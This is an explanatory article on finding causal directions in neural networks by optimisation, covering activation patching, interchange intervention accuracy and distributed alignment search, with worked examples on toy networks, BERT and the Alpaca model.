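# Finding Causal Directions in Neural Networks by Optimisation

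## Causal mediators and why they are searched for by optimisation

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers can inspect every number inside a network, but there are many, and almost none has an obvious meaning. They therefore look for the part of the network's internal state that carries a particular concept, such as the sentiment of a review or the gender of a noun, from the input to the output. The best candidate is often a direction, which is a weighted mixture of many units, rather than a single unit. Because there are infinitely many such mixtures, researchers search by optimisation, usually by gradient descent on the effect that intervening along a direction has on the output.

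### States, directions and subspaces

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every possible next token. Most current language models are transformers, which process the text in layers. At each layer and token position, the network computes a vector of numbers called activations. This vector is the state, and its layer and position (or a set of such pairs) are the site. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, a state has 896 numbers, each commonly called a neuron.

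A state is a point in a space with 896 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length one, and the value of a state along it is a weighted sum of the neurons' values. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A subspace is the span of several mutually perpendicular directions.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives one reason a network would store a concept along a mixture of neurons, which is that individual coordinates have no special status in some parts of a network. If we multiply all the word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words at the network's entrance) by an invertible matrix and apply the inverse matrix to the weights that follow, we get an identical model with completely different coordinates. The same holds for the residual stream of a transformer, the running sum to which every layer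 adds its output. We therefore have no reason to expect a concept to line up with one neuron in these parts of the network.

The other reason is superposition, the representation of more concepts than the state has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. It represented only the two most important features when the features were dense, but when each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, since a measurement along one direction also picks up a little of the features in neighbouring directions. This matters little if features rarely occur together.

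Both reasons predict polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* against inferring superposition from such neurons alone, because rotating perpendicular directions also produces them. Which reason applies makes little difference to the search, because neurons are the wrong candidates either way. One direction is also not always enough. In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which requires a two-dimensional subspace.

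### Total effect, indirect effect and mediators

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) built short movie reviews from a template with slots for an adjective and a verb. In one example, the base input is "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the source input replaces "incredible" with "horrible" and "enjoyed" with "hated". A competent model continues the base with a word like "great" and the source with a word like "terrible".

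To measure the difference one needs a number. The model's score for a token is its logit, and exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum gives probabilities. In a ratio of two probabilities the sum cancels, so that

log [p(terrible) / p(great)] = logit(terrible) − logit(great).

This is the logit difference, which equals the log odds between the two answers. If it is −4 on the base and +4 on the source, the total effect of switching the input is 8.

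A mediator is a part of the network through which some of that effect passes. The idea comes from causal inference. For example, if a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin for them, the aspirin also affects their health, so it mediates part of the drug's effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to language models by treating neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between token positions) as mediators. The indirect effect through a component is the change in the logit difference when the model runs on the base sentence with that component set to the value it takes on the source sentence. If the logit difference rises from −4 to −1, the indirect effect is 3 out of the total effect of 8. The direct effect is the change when the model runs on the source sentence with the component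 held at its base value.

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. In one of their examples, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They reported total effects as proportional changes in this ratio, which gives 92.6 here. In log odds, the change is about 4.6.

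Definitions of the indirect effect differ between papers. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) run the changed input instead of the original, restore the mediator to its original value, and measure how much of the effect disappears. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) relates the two versions to an older distinction between "pure" and "total" indirect effects. The total indirect effect and the direct effect described above always add up to the total effect. With Vig and colleagues' version, this is guaranteed only for linear models, although they found that it held approximately in practice.

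### The interchange intervention

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, runs the model on the base input but replaces part of a state with its value on the source input. The simplest form, which Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) call whole-state patching in *Whose Effect Is It?*, replaces the entire state at a site and involves no learning. In the movie review, copying the states at every position of one layer reproduces the total effect exactly, because later layers depend on the input only through those states. Copying one position usually has a smaller effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz patched only the adjective or only the verb at layer 2 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the answer moved about half as far as when they patched the whole layer.

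Subspace patching is more selective. Put the perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace into a matrix P as its columns. Then

new state = base state + PPᵀ(source state − base state).

Multiplying by Pᵀ measures how far the two states differ along each column of P, and multiplying by P turns those measurements back into a vector. The new state has the source's value along the subspace and keeps the base's value in every perpendicular direction.

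In a two-dimensional example, suppose the base state is (1, 2), the source state is (6, 2), and we patch along the single direction d = (0.6, 0.8). The difference between the states is (5, 0). Its component along d is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, and 3 times d is (1.8, 2.4), so the new state is (2.8, 4.4). Its value along d is 2.8 × 0.6 + 4.4 × 0.8 = 5.2, the same as the source's. The second coordinate was 2 in both runs but is now 4.4, which shows that a patch along a slanted direction can produce combinations of numbers that neither input produced.

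### High-level causal models and interchange intervention accuracy

A change in the output is more informative when we can compare it with a prediction. A high-level causal model can provide that prediction. It is a small, readable algorithm proposed as an account of what the network computes. For the movie review, it might have three variables: the words, the sentiment and the answer. The words determine the sentiment, which determines the answer.

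Geiger and colleagues use a richer example, the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right output is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is False. In the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair does not match. If only the variable "first pair matches" is copied from source to base, the algorithm holds False for both pairs and outputs True. If some part of the network stores that variable, copying that part from the source run to the base run should change the network's answer to True as well.

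Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level causal model's. With three shapes in four places, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 base-source pairs, few enough to test them all. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of one network by hand to implement the algorithm, and its IIA is 100%.

IIA measures how often the patched model gives the expected output, but not by what margin. In the movie review example, a patch that raises the logit difference from −4 to +0.1 scores the same as one that raises it to +9. The two patches would score differently on a log-odds measure, and several of the later disputes depend on this difference.

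### Exhaustive search and search by optimisation

Mueller and colleagues sort the possible mediators, the parts of a network one might patch, by type and then ask how to search each type. When the list of candidates is finite, one can search it exhaustively by patching each candidate in turn, recording its indirect effect, and keeping the one with the largest effect. The language model GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and Vig and colleagues tested all 144 heads one by one. A few heads in the middle layers had much larger effects than the rest, and intervening on only 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144.

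That method needs no hypothesis about how the network does the task, and it tests every candidate on its list. But it is already impractical for groups of heads, because 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Vig and colleagues therefore built their group of 10 greedily, adding the head that contributed most at each step.

Even a greedy search through a list is impossible for directions, because their weights vary continuously. A grid with ten settings for each of 896 weights would have 10⁸⁹⁶ points, far too many to try. The problem is tractable because the effect of a patch changes smoothly as the direction turns. In the two-dimensional example, if the output score is the first coordinate, patching along (0.6, 0.8) raises the score by 1.8, patching along (0.8, 0.6) raises it by 3.2, and patching along (1, 0) raises it by 5. The slope at each point shows which way to turn the direction, and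 in a real network one backward pass computes that slope for all the direction's weights at once. The search changes only the direction and leaves the network frozen.

Mueller and colleagues point out that this convenience has drawbacks. The direction's weights are new parameters that were not part of the original network. Like any fitted parameters, they can overfit, and their values can depend on randomness in training.

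Mueller and colleagues divide optimised search by whether the researcher supplies task-specific information. Supervised search, which includes probes and distributed alignment search (DAS), requires labelled data or a proposed causal model. DAS trains a subspace so that patching it makes the output follow a high-level causal model. Unsupervised search uses only the network's states, and researchers interpret the results afterwards. The argument for unsupervised search is that researchers' hypotheses can be wrong. In a network trained on the board game Othello, for example, researchers first looked for a representation of which pieces were black and which were white. A later study found that the network represented which pieces belonged to the current player and which to the opponent.

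### Four methods that do not patch during training

Most of the cases compare DAS with methods that choose a direction without measuring what an intervention along it does.

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a concept from the state. Tigges and colleagues use a linear probe, a logistic regression that learns weights w to separate positive from negative reviews. They take w, scaled to length one, as the direction. A successful probe shows that the state contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues place such a result near the bottom of their scale of evidence about a feature. Claims near the top require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

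Difference of means is simpler still, subtracting the average state on negative inputs from the average state on positive inputs. It requires no training, and the resulting direction is often close to the probe's. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 99.1% between the two.

Concept erasure removes a concept from a network's states, whereas patching swaps its value. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the states' component along the classifier's direction, and repeats until linear classifiers fail. R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) instead trains a classifier to predict the concept while optimising the choice of a small subspace whose deletion makes the classifier fail. If the deletion degrades the network's behaviour, that is evidence that the network used the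 concept, but as Geiger and colleagues point out, it does not show how.

A sparse autoencoder is the main unsupervised method. An encoder turns each state into a much longer list of values, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the state from the list. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the values' magnitudes, which keeps the list sparse. Each entry has its own direction in the decoder, and researchers then work out what it might stand for. The reconstruction is never perfect, and Shi and colleagues report a newer problem. In work from 2026, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

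### Three kinds of objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose sorting methods by what the training objective requires of an intervention's effect. Dividing them into supervised and unsupervised puts a linear probe and DAS in the same group, although the probe is fitted to the states and DAS to the effect of an intervention.

An effect-seeking objective keeps rewarding larger changes in the output. Tigges and colleagues trained their DAS direction on the logit difference after patching, which has no upper limit. Cross-entropy loss, the more common choice, also keeps falling as the logit difference grows. With two possible answers and a logit difference of z in favour of the intended one, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It is 0.018 at z = 4, the value on the unmodified source review in the example above, and 0.0003 at z = 8. Training therefore continues to increase z past the value the network reaches by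 itself.

A target-aimed objective is lowest when the intervention has a specified effect. For example, the squared error (z − 4)² is zero at z = 4 and penalises an overshoot as much as an equal shortfall. Representation-only objectives, such as difference of means, do not include the effect.

### Does the effect show what the network does?

Interventions were meant to fix a weakness of probes, which can find directions that only correlate with the answer. If changing the network's state along a direction changes the answer as intended, the direction has a causal link to the answer. But the effect is harder to interpret when a search has selected the direction for having it. The network may normally use that direction to produce its answer, or the search may only have found a way to change the answer.

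The sentiment study offers some evidence for both sides. Tigges and colleagues patched single directions in Pythia-1.4b, another open language model, on templated reviews with adjectives that the search had not seen. They scored each method by the change in logit difference, scaled so that patching the whole state scores exactly 100%, as Tanyel and Ayvaz note. A random direction scored 0.4%, difference of means 73.9%, and the DAS direction 109.8%, which is more than patching the entire state that contains it. On real review phrases, the DAS direction flipped the answer 53.5% of the time, against 17.4% for difference of means, an advantage that is hard to attribute to memorised templates.

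The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the output score is the first coordinate plus twice the second. Copying the whole source state raises the score by 5. Copying only the component along (0.6, 0.8) raises it by 6.6, because the patch also increases the second coordinate to 4.4. If the second coordinate is 2 on every normal input, the network never uses it to distinguish inputs. A search that rewards larger effects would still select this direction over (1, 0), the direction along which the two inputs actually differ.

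## Distributed alignment search in small networks

Early tests of high-level causal models matched each variable with its own group of neurons, which researchers picked by hand or found by trying groups one after another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced DAS to replace this approach in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS uses gradient descent to search over all subspaces of the state, rather than only groups of neurons.

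### A network turned by 20 degrees

Their first example is small enough to work through by hand. The network receives two inputs, each 0 (False) or 1 (True), and should answer True only if both are 1. It has two neurons,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and its output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, which counts as True when it is positive. The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the state (h₁, h₂) is the input (x₁, x₂) turned by 20° around the origin. The output is −1.80 for (0, 0), −1.20 for (0, 1), −0.52 for (1, 0) and +0.08 for (1, 1), so the network is right on all four inputs.

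The high-level causal model has a variable V₁ that holds the first input, a variable V₂ that holds the second, and an answer that is True if both are. Neuron h₁ does not store V₁, as a test with base input (0, 1) and source input (1, 1) shows. Copying V₁ from source to base makes both variables True, so the high-level model answers True. In the network, h₁ is −0.34 on the base and 0.60 on the source. Copying the source value of h₁ into the base run, while h₂ stays at its base value of 0.94, gives an output of 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means False rather than True.

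We now turn the state back by 20° before swapping anything. The new coordinates, y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂, equal the two inputs. The base has (y₁, y₂) = (0, 1) and the source has (1, 1). Replacing the base's y₁ with the source's gives (1, 1), which turns forward into the state (0.60, 1.28). The output is +0.08, so the network now returns True, as the high-level model does.

In that pair the base and source share their second input, so the patched state is the same as the source state. A harder case is base (0, 1) with source (1, 0). The network outputs False for both, but under the high-level model the combination should give True. Swapping y₁ again produces (1, 1) and an output of +0.08. The network therefore implements the high-level model along directions at 20° to its neurons, and the first test failed only because it used the neurons themselves as coordinates.

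### The search and its loss

In this example the angle was known in advance, but DAS has to find it. In a larger network, DAS has to find a rotation in hundreds of dimensions.

1. Choose a high-level causal model, a site in the network, and a number of dimensions k for each variable.
2. Sample a base input and a source input. Run the high-level model on the base with the variable's value copied from the source. Its answer is the label.
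3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply each state at the site by Qᵀ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that its columns are perpendicular unit vectors.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the base state with the source's.
5. Multiply by Q to return to the original coordinates, and run the rest of the network.
6. Compare the network's output with the label, and adjust Q to reduce the difference. The network and the high-level model stay frozen.

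To swap two variables at once, the method samples two source inputs and takes the first k coordinates from one and the next k from the other. Geiger and colleagues mixed single and double swaps at random during training.

Write N_Q(b, s) for the patched network's output probabilities on base b and source s, and H(b, s) for the high-level model's answer after the corresponding swap. The loss is

L(Q) = Σ CE(N_Q(b, s), H(b, s)),

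summed over the sampled pairs. CE is the cross-entropy, which for a definite label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to it. IIA could not serve as the loss itself, because a very small turn of Q usually changes none of the answers, so there is no slope to follow. Cross-entropy does have a slope, but it also makes DAS effect-seeking.

The two-neuron network shows what keeps such a search in check. Suppose we patch along a direction at angle θ to the first neuron. For the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), the output is

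−1.20 + cos(θ − 20°) × (cos θ + sin θ).

This is −0.26 at 0° and +0.08 at 20°, but it peaks at about +0.15 when θ is 32.5°. A search that used only this pair would therefore turn well past the right direction. Adding the base (1, 1) with the source (1, 0) corrects this. Both have 1 as their first input, so swapping V₁ should change nothing. The output stays at +0.08 at 20°, but it falls to −0.22 at 32.5°, which makes the answer wrong. Training pairs on which the answer should stay the same are therefore as important as those on which it should flip.

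Every direction between about 14° and 23° gives the right answer on all 16 pairs of base and source inputs, so IIA does not determine the angle precisely.

### Keeping the matrix orthogonal

The columns of Q are perpendicular, so swapping the state's values along some of them leaves its values along the others unchanged. The columns also have length one, so Q rotates the state without stretching it. An ordinary gradient step on the entries of Q would destroy both properties. Geiger and colleagues therefore used a tool from PyTorch, a software library for training neural networks, that builds Q from unconstrained numbers.

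One way to keep a matrix Q orthogonal during training is to compute it as the matrix exponential Q = exp(A), where A is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is −A. The transpose of Q is then exp(−A), which is also the inverse of Q, so Q is orthogonal. In two dimensions, A has one free parameter, the angle by which Q rotates the space. PyTorch also offers the Cayley map, Q = (I + A/2)(I − A/2)⁻¹, and products of Householder reflections, each of which reflects the space across a hyperplane. In all three methods, gradient descent changes the underlying parameters, and Q is orthogonal whatever their values.

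Most of Q turns out to be unnecessary. Let P contain its first k columns and R the rest. Rotating, swapping and rotating back gives

PPᵀ(source state) + RRᵀ(base state).

Since PPᵀ + RRᵀ is the identity matrix, this equals base state + PPᵀ(source state − base state), which is the formula for subspace patching. R no longer appears, so only the k columns of P need to be learned. Geiger and colleagues already noted that this takes fewer numbers. A two-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional state needs about 512 × 2 = 1,024 numbers, against 262,144 for the full matrix. The versions of DAS in two later benchmarks for interpretability methods, *RAVEL* (2024) and *MIB* (2025), learn only the k columns. To keep the columns of a non-square matrix orthonormal, PyTorch uses Householder reflections by default.

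DAS can identify a subspace but not particular axes inside it, because rotating the k columns of P within their span does not change PPᵀ.

The researcher still has to choose k and the site. Laird (2024) points out in *Distributed Alignment Search* that this means repeating the search for each candidate size, although a later version of DAS learns the size together with the rotation. The transformation doesn't have to be a rotation, since any invertible and differentiable map would fit the definition. Later work on non-linear maps showed how much this choice matters.

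### Hierarchical equality

In the first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on the hierarchical equality task. Each layer had 16 neurons in one version and 32 in another. Each object was a random vector, and the network reached 100% accuracy even on objects absent from its training data.

This accuracy does not show how the network solves the task, because several high-level models give the same answers. Geiger and colleagues compared three. The first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The second has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the first pair matches. The third also has a single intermediate variable, but it holds the identity of the first object, and the model makes all its comparisons at the end. They fitted the rotation for each model on 640,000 generated examples, half labelled True and half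 False, so that a constant answer would score 50%.

For comparison, they used two neuron-aligned methods. One slides a window along the layer and tests each block of adjacent neurons. The other converts the learned rotation matrix into the nearest one-to-one matching of neurons with coordinates. It does this by repeatedly taking the largest remaining entry and striking out its row and column. The table gives the best IIA each approach reached.

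| Variables in the high-level model | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Best neuron-aligned result, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 67% | 53% | 73% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 99% | 65% | 50% | 64% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 55% | 52% | 54% |

In layer 1, DAS found subspaces that behave like the two equality variables. The 100% result used eight dimensions per variable in the 16-neuron network, so the two variables together filled the layer. One dimension per variable still gave 88%, and two gave 97%. The fall in later layers may have happened because the network had already begun to merge the two comparisons into its final answer, but the experiment does not test this.

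The near-chance scores in the last row matter as much as the 100% because they show that a flexible search does not make every algorithm look right. DAS had the same freedom to fit that model and could not. The neuron-aligned scores are less conclusive because the window search covered few of the possible groups. Converting the learned rotation scored 73% for the two equalities, against 60% for the window search, so the search had missed better groups. Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing all groups of 16 among 32 neurons would take 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 19 years, whereas DAS took 502 seconds.

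They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which answer the task correctly only half the time. In small networks, IIA did not rise above chance, but it increased as they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They interpret the experiment as a check that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The results support that claim for hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons, but are closer to a warning for very wide layers, where a search with enough directions to choose from partly succeeded in making a network follow an algorithm it had never learned.

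### Lexical entailment

The second experiment used BERT, a language model with 12 layers and 768-dimensional states. Geiger and colleagues trained it further to decide whether one sentence entails another that differs from it in one word, and it learned the task perfectly. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the relation, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail that they are not playing instruments, although sitars are instruments.

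The proposed high-level model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. The model reverses the relation between the words if there is a negation and otherwise returns it unchanged. The alternative models keep only the entailment variable, or only the identity of one of the words. Geiger and colleagues searched the state of a special token at the start of the input, which BERT uses to make its final classification. A rotation of the states at all positions together would have been too large to train.

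| Variables in the high-level model | DAS, layer 7 | DAS, layer 9 | DAS, layer 11 | Nearest neuron-aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and entailment | 67% | 100% | 92% | 51% |
| Entailment only | 91% | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Identity of one word | 89% | 96% | 93% | 50% |

The last column leaves out the window search. All nine scores that the paper prints for it are identical to those of the equality experiment, so they may be a copying error.

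The perfect score for negation and entailment used 256 dimensions for each variable, two thirds of the state in total. DAS has an even greater advantage over neurons here than in the equality network. But the alternative high-level models also fit far better. One that stores only one word reaches 96%, whereas its counterpart in the equality task stayed near chance. Geiger and colleagues suggest ranking high-level models by IIA to judge which approximates a network better when the match is imperfect, and by that measure entailment ranks highest.

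### Splitting a variable into its parts

A further test complicates that conclusion. Suppose the base sentences contain "car" and "vehicle", where the first word entails the second, and the source sentences contain "instrument" and "sitar", where it does not. If a subspace stores whether the first word entails the second, copying it from source to base transfers the answer "no". If it stores the two words, copying it transfers "instrument" and "sitar". Later layers that compare the words they receive will then produce the same output, so IIA is 100% in both cases.

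One has to swap only part of the subspace to tell whether it stores two words or only a yes or no. If it stores two words, some part of it should hold the second word alone. Replacing "vehicle" with "taxi" in that part, while leaving "car" in place, should make the network behave as if its input were "car" and "taxi". If the subspace stores only a yes or no, swapping part of it can't have this effect.

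Geiger and colleagues froze the rotation they had already learned and trained another one inside the subspace, to find a subspace half the size that behaves like the identity of one input. They did this for entailment in layer 9 of BERT and for the first pair in layer 1 of the equality network. They found a word's identity within the entailment subspace with an IIA of 97% to 98%, but the best IIA for an object's identity within the equality subspace was 51%.

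They concluded that what had looked like an entailment variable in BERT was a "data structure" containing two words. In the equality network, by contrast, the subspace represents whether the objects match, independently of which objects they are. The equality conclusion depends on their failure to find a smaller subspace that works, like the one they found in BERT, and they tested only linear subspaces of half the original size. The earlier search for the first object's identity gives this conclusion some support, because it covered the whole of layer 1 and did no better than 52%.

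Perfect IIA therefore did not establish what BERT represented at the site. The high-level model correctly specified that only the relation between the words affects the answer, but BERT had not yet computed that relation at the point of intervention.

### Constructive causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues describe their perfect scores as cases of constructive causal abstraction, an exact relation between a network and a high-level model. It is always relative to an alignment, which does two things. It assigns each high-level variable its own set of coordinates in the network, after any rotation, and it supplies a function τ that translates the values of those coordinates into values of the variable. A high-level model H is a constructive abstraction of a network N if

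τ(N with intervention i, run on x) = H with intervention τ(i), run on τ(x)

for every input x and every intervention i that the alignment can translate. On the left, we intervene in the network and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the input and the intervention first, and then run the high-level model. The two routes must always arrive at the same values.

The translation τ can merge values. In BERT, it may map thousands of different word pairs to the single value "entails", provided they all have the same effect on the answer. The entailment model can therefore satisfy the definition even though the subspace holds words.

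In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues construct τ by running the network on each input and pairing the values in the chosen coordinates with the high-level variable's value on the same input. Values that no input produces have no translation, so interventions that set the coordinates to them do not count. If two inputs produce the same coordinate values but different values of the high-level variable, no consistent τ exists and the abstraction fails.

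If a network is small enough, like the hand-built one for hierarchical equality, researchers can check the definition completely. A program can run all 531,441 swaps of both variables from two sources, as well as the swaps of a single variable. The trained networks take arbitrary vectors or sentences as inputs, so researchers can only test a sample.

A single mismatch in a sample is enough to refute an abstraction. In the conjunction network, the pair with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1) shows that neuron h₁ does not store V₁. But the swap fails on only this one of the 16 pairs, so the wrong alignment still has an IIA of 15/16, or 93.75%. A random sample of ten pairs, drawn with replacement, would miss the failure 52% of the time, and a sample of 50 would miss it 4% of the time. The right answer is False for 12 of the 16 pairs, so 93.75% should be compared with the 75% that a network would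 score by always answering False.

Testing a sample of pairs cannot prove that an abstraction always holds, but it can bound the failure rate. If n independent new pairs show no mismatch, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 19,200 pairs, the size of the held-out set in the equality experiment, this bound is 0.016%. The tabulated scores support a weaker claim because Geiger and colleagues computed them on the training pairs, took the best of three random starts and rounded to two decimals. With that rounding, a printed 1.00 could include a failure on one pair in 200.

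Any such rate also depends on how the researcher draws the pairs. *Causal Abstraction* explicitly includes the distribution of interventions in its definition of IIA, and giving the failing pair more weight could lower the score for neuron h₁ as far as zero. Geiger and colleagues mention a stricter alternative from earlier work that takes the largest mismatch instead of the average, so that many successes cannot mask rare failures.

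Low scores are ambiguous for a different reason. A mismatch rules out only the alignment tested, and another may still work, as the 20° rotation did after the neurons had failed. When DAS returns a low IIA, the high-level model may be wrong. It is also possible that the search used the wrong site or subspace size, that the variable lies on a curved surface no rotation can isolate, or that gradient descent stopped at a poor local optimum. Geiger and colleagues found that the starting point of the rotation matters, so they ran each search three times.

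## Learning the size of the subspace in the Alpaca model

DAS finds a good subspace of a given size, but the researcher has to guess the size. Geiger and colleagues could try several sizes in a layer of 16 neurons, whereas a state in a large language model has thousands of dimensions. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation by gradient descent. They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters trained to follow instructions.

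### A boundary that gradient descent can move

The number of dimensions is a whole number, so the loss has no slope that would show whether to raise or lower it. Boundless DAS uses boundaries that can take any value instead. After the rotation, the coordinates have a fixed order, and each variable gets the ones between a lower boundary a and an upper boundary b. Coordinate i has the weight

Mᵢ = σ((i − a)/β) × σ((b − i)/β),

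where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The first factor is close to 1 well above a, and the second is close to 1 well below b, so the product is close to 1 only between the two. Each coordinate then becomes a weighted average of the two runs:

new value = (1 − Mᵢ) × base value + Mᵢ × source value.

Rotating back gives the patched state. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in DAS, but it now also has a gradient with respect to the boundaries.

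The temperature β controls how gradual the transition is. Suppose the boundaries are 1,000 and 1,400. At β = 50, the weight is 0.96 in the middle of the range, 0.50 at coordinate 1,400 and 0.27 at 1,450. Many coordinates near the boundary therefore influence which way it moves. Wu and colleagues lowered β from 50 to 0.1 during training. At 0.1, the weight is above 0.9999 at coordinate 1,399 and below 0.0001 at 1,401. For the final evaluation they rounded every weight to 0 or 1, which turns the intervention into ordinary subspace patching.

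Testing every subspace size for a state of 1,024 dimensions would take 1,024 searches per variable with ordinary DAS, but only one with Boundless DAS. A single search in Alpaca took about an hour and a half on one GPU, so testing all 4,096 sizes separately would take about 256 days for each site. In practice, researchers using ordinary DAS try a few sizes and risk missing the right one.

However, Boundless DAS has to learn the whole rotation matrix rather than only k of its columns, because any coordinate might end up inside the boundaries. For Alpaca's 4,096-dimensional states, the matrix has 16.8 million entries. Joining the states at ten token positions would have required 1.6 billion entries, too many for the GPUs that Wu and colleagues used, so they searched one position at a time.

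Many researchers still set the subspace's size by hand. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), which examines addition and subtraction, compares 16, 22 and 32 dimensions. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a single dimension, following earlier linguistic work.

### Comparing prices

Wu and colleagues gave Alpaca two bounds, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, followed by a price, and told it to answer "yes" if the price was between them and "no" otherwise. They drew the prices at random between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars and kept the two bounds between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many errors when the gap was smaller or larger. With gaps in this range, it was right 85% of the time. Most of the other open models they tried in 2023 struggled with tasks that required an intermediate step.

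They proposed four high-level causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- **Left boundary:** one variable records whether the price is above the lower bound, and the final step checks the upper bound.
- **Left and right boundary:** two variables record the two comparisons, and the answer is "yes" if both are true.
- **Midpoint distance:** a variable holds the midpoint of the bounds, and the answer is "yes" if the price is no further from it than half the width of the range.
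- **Bracket identity:** a variable holds the pair of bounds.

Interchange interventions can distinguish these models. For example, a base input might have bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50, while a source input has bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The correct answer to both is "no". The source price is above its lower bound, so copying the result of that comparison into the base changes the left-boundary model's output to "yes", since 1.50 is below the base's upper bound of 7.50. Copying the source's midpoint of 6.00 or its pair of bounds leaves the output at "no", because 1.50 is too far from that midpoint and outside those bounds.

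The search covered seven of Alpaca's 32 layers and every token position from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. It also included the token just before the price as a control, since no comparison is possible there. Each search used 20,000 training examples and 1,000 separate test examples, and Wu and colleagues reported the best of three random starts. The table gives the highest IIA at any site, next to the approximate IIA of a random rotation.

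| High-level causal model | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 90% | 50% |
| Left and right boundary | 86% | 50% |
| Midpoint distance | 70% | 60% |
| Bracket identity | 72% | 60% |

Alpaca's accuracy of 85% is a rough ceiling for these scores, although a patch can occasionally correct one of its errors. Both boundary models reach this ceiling. The other two cover only 40% to 50% of the distance from their baseline to the ceiling, which is still substantial, so the evidence against them comes from comparing them with the boundary models. The scores at different sites support the same ranking, since the boundary models score well at a few sites and close to the baseline elsewhere, whereas the scores of the other two are spread over all positions.

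For the two comparisons together, IIA was 83% in layer 10 at a position shortly after the price, compared with 53% for a random rotation. IIA dropped at the next four positions and was high again at the last token in later layers. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca finishes the comparisons soon after reading the price and later copies the results to the position where it answers.

Geiger and colleagues had split the subspaces they learned in BERT into smaller parts, but the Alpaca study did not do this. A subspace that stored the price and the lower bound, and left later layers to compare them, could therefore produce the same scores as one that stored the result of the comparison, if Alpaca used another copy of the price to check the upper bound.

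### Changed contexts and instructions

A rotation with 16.8 million entries might fit peculiarities of the training prompts. To test for this, Wu and colleagues froze the learned alignments and changed the inputs. They trained one alignment on prompts with fixed bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, then tested it with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. The highest IIA was 94% with the first bounds and 95% with the second.

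Next they put irrelevant sentences, such as "Fish run deep-sea detective agencies.", in front of the instruction, and the highest IIA for the two-comparison model fell from 86% to 83%. It was also 83% when the instruction asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". With this change of answer words, the scores fell mainly in the last layers at the final token, where the state presumably contains the particular answer word as well as the comparisons.

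The results on inputs that Alpaca got wrong are harder to interpret. IIA on 1,000 of them was 71%, which Wu and colleagues regard as a sign that the model used the same mechanism and narrowly missed the right answer. They compare this score with a task accuracy of zero. But the task has only two possible answers, and Alpaca already gave the wrong one for each base input. When the swap should reverse the correct answer, a patch with no effect therefore also produces the expected answer, so the appropriate baseline is well above zero.

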